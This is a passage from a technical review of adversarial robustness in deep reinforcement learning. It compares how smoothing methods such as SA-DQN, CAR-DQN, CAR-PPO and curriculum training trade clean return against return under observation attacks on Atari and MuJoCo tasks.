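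The same attack at the same stated ε can give different results in two papers. The SA-PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with a relaxation in 2020 have clean returns on Hopper and Walker2d within a point of those in the 2021 paper, so they are probably the same agents. Yet the Hopper agent's return under random noise fell from 3,709 in the first paper to 2,710 in the second, while the Walker2d agent's return under Robust Sarsa rose from 2,168 to 3,808. The 2020 paper's appendix suggests that it used a smaller radius for Hopper. A smaller radius that year could explain the fall but not the rise. A new method's lead over SA-PPO is therefore convincing only if the same code attacked both agents.

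## What smoothing costs when nobody attacks

Smoothness training has lowered clean return in some experiments and more than doubled it in others. Each row of this table compares agents from the same study with and without a smoothing method. The LipsNet++ results come from Ahn and colleagues, and the others come from Zhang and colleagues. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a pole and holds it upright. Its returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

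| Task | Method | Clean return without it | Clean return with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | SA-DQN, relaxation | 34 | 30 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN, relaxation | 1,308 | 1,235 |
| Hopper | SA-DDPG, relaxation | 3,302 | 3,128 |
| LunarLander | PPO + LipsNet++ | 221 | 135 |
| Pendulum | PPO + LipsNet++ | −218 | −671 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO, SGLD | 5,271 | 6,624 |
| Ant | SA-DDPG, relaxation | 1,487 | 2,254 |
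| Walker2d | SA-DDPG, relaxation | 1,870 | 4,540 |

These gains and losses don't show whether robustness lowers the best reward an agent can get without an attack. The plain agents had stopped well short of the best policy, so smoothed agents could outperform them even if robustness does lower that maximum. Where smoothed agents did worse, training may have missed a policy that is both robust and good.

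On Pendulum, training PPO agents with LipsNet++ clearly failed. Their return fell, and their smoothness score rose from 0.469 to 0.553, which means they became rougher. CAPS made PPO agents slightly smoother on the same task and improved their return to −175. With SAC, LipsNet++ made the agents smoother without lowering their return.

### When nearby states need different actions

An agent without memory can't tell two states apart if an attacker can show it the same observation in both. If the two states need different actions, the agent has to choose the wrong action in one of them. If no reachable states conflict in this way, some policy takes the best action under every allowed attack, so it is robust without losing reward when nobody attacks.

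With an ℓ∞ ball, two states can share an observation only if no coordinate differs by more than 2ε. For Atari at ε = 1/255, that limit is two brightness steps per pixel. A moving car or ball usually changes some pixels by much more than that, so a real conflict is unlikely to explain SA-DQN's loss on Freeway. A robot's states, by contrast, vary continuously, so the balls around neighboring states always overlap.

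For the car that navigates by GPS, how much the overlap matters depends on the width of the gap in the wall. Suppose the gap begins 10 m along the road and the GPS can be wrong by up to 1 m. A car that turns when the GPS reads 11 m is actually between 10 and 12 m along the road. If the gap is at least 2 m wide, the car always gets through, and the only drawback of robustness is that the car turns slightly late when the GPS is right. If the gap is narrower, no reading guarantees a safe turn, so a robust car has to take another road, even though a car with a correct GPS could use the gap every time.

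### The consistency assumption

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that such conflicts are rare enough to set aside. Let Q\* be the Q-function of the best policy in the ordinary MDP. Their consistency assumption is that, for every state s, the same action has the highest Q\* at every point of B(s).

Under this assumption, they prove that the best ordinary policy is also the best policy under attack. The core of the argument is that when the attacker shows ŝ, the policy picks the best action for ŝ, which is also the best action for s. The attack therefore doesn't change the policy's return, and no policy can get a higher return under attack than the best policy gets without one.

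The assumption fails in every state of the three-state example, where the attacker can show any state in place of any other and no memoryless policy keeps the full return. It is also very restrictive if the states form one connected region. Any two states are then linked by a chain of states, each less than ε from the next, and the best action has to stay the same along the chain. The same action would therefore be best in every state, and the agent could ignore its observations.

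Li and colleagues don't expect the assumption to hold exactly. They estimate that it fails on a set of states with volume about εᵈ, where d is the number of coordinates. But they derive this figure only for a finite number of states in which two actions tie. If Q\* is continuous and there are two or more dimensions, the ties have to form a boundary between regions where different actions are best, which isolated points can't do.

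Suppose the states fill a unit square and the best action changes at a vertical line through the middle. At ε = 0.05, the assumption fails in a strip that covers 10% of the square, whereas the ball around a single tied state covers 1%. In Hopper's 11 dimensions the difference would be far larger, because the volume near a boundary shrinks in proportion to ε, while the volume of a ball shrinks in proportion to ε¹¹.

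A small volume of the state space can also contain most of the states an agent visits. For example, when an agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, the best push switches direction near the upright position, where a good agent keeps the pole nearly all the time.

A wrong push near the upright position does little harm. If Q\* changes by at most Lε between s and any observation ŝ in its ball, the best action for ŝ is at most 2Lε worse in s than the best action for s. Over a whole episode, an attacker can therefore reduce the best ordinary policy's return by at most 2Lε/(1−γ). This argument supports Li and colleagues' position better than the volume estimate does, because it also covers states near the boundary. It fails where Q\* jumps, as at the edge of the gap in the wall, where turning slightly too early ends in a crash.

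*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption with a limit on the attacker, who may show only observations that have the same best action as the true state. The paper treats the difference from the SA-MDP as negligible in complex environments. In the three-state example, however, this attacker can only swap S₂ and S₃, which both have "stay" as their best action. The new theorem holds there because this limit excludes the attacks that cause the conflict.

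### Why a small average error isn't enough

DQN is meant to learn Q\*, so if the best ordinary policy is nearly robust, DQN agents should be too, but they collapse under attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to how DQN measures error. The Bellman error is the difference between Q(s, a) and its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Ordinary training reduces an average of this error, which can be tiny even if the network is badly wrong in many small regions of the state space.

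Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 and action A is always worth 1 more than action B. A network estimates both values correctly except in a hundred evenly spaced intervals of width 0.0001, where it overestimates B by 2. The agent chooses the wrong action in only 1% of states, and the average error in B's value is 0.02. But every state is within 0.005 of such an interval, so an attacker who can shift the observed state by that much can make the agent choose the wrong action in every state.

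Li and colleagues prove that this can happen with an arbitrarily small average error. The largest error, or infinity norm, doesn't have this weakness. In the example, a network whose largest error is below 0.5 always ranks A above B. Li and colleagues also show that a small Bellman infinity-error keeps the network close to Q\*, which a small average Bellman error doesn't guarantee.

By the standard bound, the largest distance from Q\* is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, an action whose value is 0.2 above the next best is guaranteed to be ranked correctly only if the Bellman error is below 0.001 in every state. A deep network is unlikely to achieve this, so the theorem is a reason to use a loss but not a guarantee about the trained agent.

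The theorem also doesn't show that an infinity norm is the only remedy. The network's output needs a slope of at least 40,000 to rise by 2 and fall again within an interval of width 0.0001, so a limit on the Lipschitz constant would rule out such spikes too.

### CAR-DQN

Nobody can compute the largest Bellman error over all states, so Li and colleagues approximate it in a method called CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN). For each stored step from sᵢ to s′ᵢ with action aᵢ and reward rᵢ, they compute the largest error in the ball,

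eᵢ = max { | rᵢ + γ max Q(s′ᵢ, a′) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ) | : ŝ ∈ B(sᵢ) },

and minimize the weighted sum Σ wᵢeᵢ, with each wᵢ proportional to exp(eᵢ/λ). If four steps have errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last gets 95% of the weight at λ = 1. At λ = 0, only the step with the largest error counts, and at infinite λ all steps count equally.

If the target is 1.0 and Q is 0.9 at the true state but 0.7 somewhere in the ball, the ordinary error is 0.1 and e is 0.3. The loss therefore pulls Q toward the same target throughout the ball. This makes CAR-DQN a smoothness method, although it has no separate penalty or weight κ. Q(·, a) can vary by at most 2e within the ball, a limit that SA-DQN's hinge doesn't set.

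In the main comparison, all the robust agents started from the same plain DQN agent and trained for another 4.5 million steps with a relaxation at ε = 1/255. The table, from the 2025 paper, gives the clean return and then the return under a ten-step PGD attack:

| Game | DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL | WocaR | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 → 0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 33.1 → 33.3 | 30.8 → 31.0 | 33.2 → 33.2 |
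| BankHeist | 1,317 → 22 | 1,236 → 1,232 | 1,342 → 1,342 | 1,315 → 1,312 | 1,350 → 1,348 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 → 0 | 46,372 → 44,960 | 46,224 → 45,990 | 43,686 → 45,636 | 49,398 → 49,456 |

In Pong, every agent scored 21 without an attack, and the robust ones still scored 21 under attack. RADIAL and CAR-DQN show that SA-DQN's losses on Freeway and BankHeist were mostly avoidable at this radius. The gains over plain DQN on RoadRunner are less informative, because the plain agent seems not to have been trained for the extra 4.5 million steps.

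CAR-DQN is worse in some respects. In all four games, the relaxation certified fewer of CAR-DQN's actions than of SA-DQN's. On RoadRunner, a PGD attack at 3/255 reduced CAR-DQN's return to 28,588, while RADIAL still scored 42,162. Li and colleagues attacked the Atari agents only with PGD and MinBest, and a learned attacker would be a harder test.

Li and colleagues' ablations raise doubts about their explanation. In the first column below, the agents trained on the ordinary average Bellman error, with no search for bad observations. The other agents trained with CAR-DQN's loss and different values of λ:

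| Game | Ordinary average error | Infinite λ (plain average) | λ = 1 | λ = 0 (worst step only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 → −21.0 | 20.6 → 20.7 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 → 0 | 31.5 → 30.9 | 33.3 → 33.2 | 31.6 → 31.5 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 → 27 | 1,326 → 1,316 | 1,356 → 1,357 | 1,308 → 1,289 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 → 0 | 40,890 → 36,760 | 49,500 → 48,230 | 25,160 → 24,540 |

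Averaging over the batch still gave robust agents if training used the largest error in each ball. The version with λ = 0 comes closest to the infinity norm, but it collapsed on RoadRunner. Most of the robustness therefore comes from covering the ball around each state, which the other smoothness methods also do. Giving more weight to the worst steps is a useful refinement.

### Loose bounds and early penalties

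Relaxations can penalize functions that are already flat, which could explain part of SA-DQN's drop in clean return. SA-DQN's clean return was lower with a relaxation than with PGD on Freeway, but higher on RoadRunner. CAR-DQN still scored 33.2 on Freeway with IBP, usually the looser kind of relaxation, so loose bounds may reduce returns with one loss function but not another.

A penalty can also do harm if it begins before the agent has learned the task. This can't be the whole explanation for SA-DQN, which already trains for 1.5 million steps without its penalty. Ahn and colleagues tested the idea directly by comparing CATS's gradually rising weight with constant weights. The table gives the clean return on Ant:

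| Penalty weight | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,411 | 3,656 |
| Constant, half the final weight | 3,024 | 3,129 |
| Constant, the final weight | 2,973 | 2,572 |
| Rising to the final weight | 2,973 | 4,251 |

With SAC, a constant penalty lowered return, and doubling its weight lowered return further. Increasing the weight during training raised return, and the resulting agents were about as smooth as those trained with a constant weight half as large. With PPO, every version of the penalty doubled return, and the schedule made no difference. The same penalty on the same robot can therefore lower or raise return depending on the base algorithm.

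Across Ant, Hopper and Walker2d with both algorithms, the rising penalty weight beat both constant weights in five of six cases. However, the 95% confidence intervals, from ten training runs each, overlap in every case except SAC on Ant, so the evidence for delaying the penalty is encouraging but comes mainly from one case.

Even with a schedule, smoothing over a wider region than the task allows still lowers returns after the agent has learned the task. On LunarLander and Pendulum, Ahn and colleagues extended CATS's penalty over a wider neighborhood by adding noise to the next state. The policies became less sensitive to their observations, but their returns fell.

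### CAR-PPO and sensitivity to tuning

In 2025, Li and colleagues extended their method to PPO. CAR-PPO evaluates the probability ratio ρ at the observation in the ball that makes PPO's clipped objective worst, then gives more weight to the worst steps in the batch. It searches for the worst ratio with gradients, whereas RADIAL-PPO gets it from bounds. Ordinary PGD works here because this objective usually has a nonzero gradient at the true state, unlike SA-PPO's squared change in the action. A weight κ, chosen from 0.1, 0.3 and 1, mixes the result with the ordinary PPO loss.

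The accompanying theorems replace the Bellman error with the KL divergence between the learned policy and an ideal one. If the largest divergence is small, they limit the volume of states with a harmful observation nearby to about 2ε. That figure is right for a one-dimensional task with one boundary between actions, but with two boundaries the volume is 4ε. The theory also assumes a finite set of actions, so it doesn't cover the MuJoCo robots on which Li and colleagues tested CAR-PPO.

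They trained 17 agents per method and reported the median. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under six attacks, including two learned attackers:

| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | CAR-PPO, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 3,518 → 1,286 | 3,711 → 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 4,622 → 336 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,755 → 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 5,053 → 4,860 |
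| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 5,367 → 2,355 | 5,029 → 3,099 |

On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO matched plain PPO's clean return and lost less than 10% of it under attack. These results depend heavily on λ, though. With everything else fixed, the PGD version gave:

| λ | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,247 → 1,098 | 4,751 → 4,354 |
| 100 | 4,755 → 4,303 | 3,291 → 2,991 |
| 1,000 | 3,400 → 1,362 | 5,053 → 4,860 |

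The best setting for Walker2d is the worst for HalfCheetah, and returns don't consistently rise or fall as λ increases. This looks more like unstable training than a tradeoff between performance and robustness, because a tradeoff should lower clean return while raising return under attack, and here the two rise and fall together.

### Raising the radius in stages

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) observed the same pattern when they trained RADIAL agents at increasing radii. Large drops in clean return often came with drops in robustness, as the network began to collapse. Their remedy is a curriculum that discards failed runs.

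The curriculum is a list of increasing radii. At each radius, the program trains several agents, all starting from the best agent so far, and tests each under attack at that radius. It ends the stage early if an agent does well enough, and keeps the best one for the next stage. If that agent already withstands attacks at some of the larger radii, the program can skip them. For RADIAL training, the program also repeats a run if the clean return falls below a threshold, and it ends the curriculum if this keeps happening over several stages.

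RADIAL's interval bounds are too loose to be useful at large radii, so Wu and Vorobeychik also train on perturbations from a gradient attack. In Pong, their agents played almost perfectly at radii of up to 25/255. They report that RADIAL-DQN scored −17.7 at 5/255 under a 30-step PGD attack, but Li and colleagues measured a perfect 21 at that radius under a ten-step attack.

The Pong result shows that the failure of earlier agents at 5/255 wasn't due to a real conflict. Raising ε slowly isn't enough by itself, since Wu and Vorobeychik found that a curriculum with one run per stage worked extremely poorly. Selecting good runs seems essential, but ten stages with up to five runs each could require 50 training runs. The final agent's clean return also understates how much clean return a typical run loses, because the program discards the runs that did badly.

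### How much of the loss is avoidable

On Freeway, SA-DQN with a relaxation scored 3.9 points lower than plain DQN, and CAR-DQN scored 0.7 lower, so at least 82% of SA-DQN's loss was avoidable. The rest may be avoidable too, because CAR-DQN with PGD scored 34.0 without an attack and 33.7 with one, though the relaxation couldn't certify any of its actions. On BankHeist and Pendulum, other methods avoided the whole loss.

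For robots, whether robustness conflicts with clean return depends on the task. CAR-PPO's results on Walker2d and HalfCheetah leave little room for a conflict at the radii tested, unless a stronger attacker can lower those agents' returns. On Hopper and Ant, CAR-PPO lost 55% and 38% of its clean return under attack. Nobody knows the best return a policy could achieve under attack on these two tasks, so it is unclear whether a more robust agent would have to move more slowly when nobody attacks.

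Averaging the loss in clean return across studies would mean little, because the same method on the same task gives inconsistent results. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's clean return was 49% below plain PPO's in Sun and colleagues' tests, but only 5% below in Li and colleagues' tests at the same radius of 0.15. Most of this difference comes from the plain PPO agents, which scored 7,117 in the first study and 5,048 in the second. On Ant, Li and colleagues' plain PPO agents scored almost four times as much as Ahn and colleagues' did.
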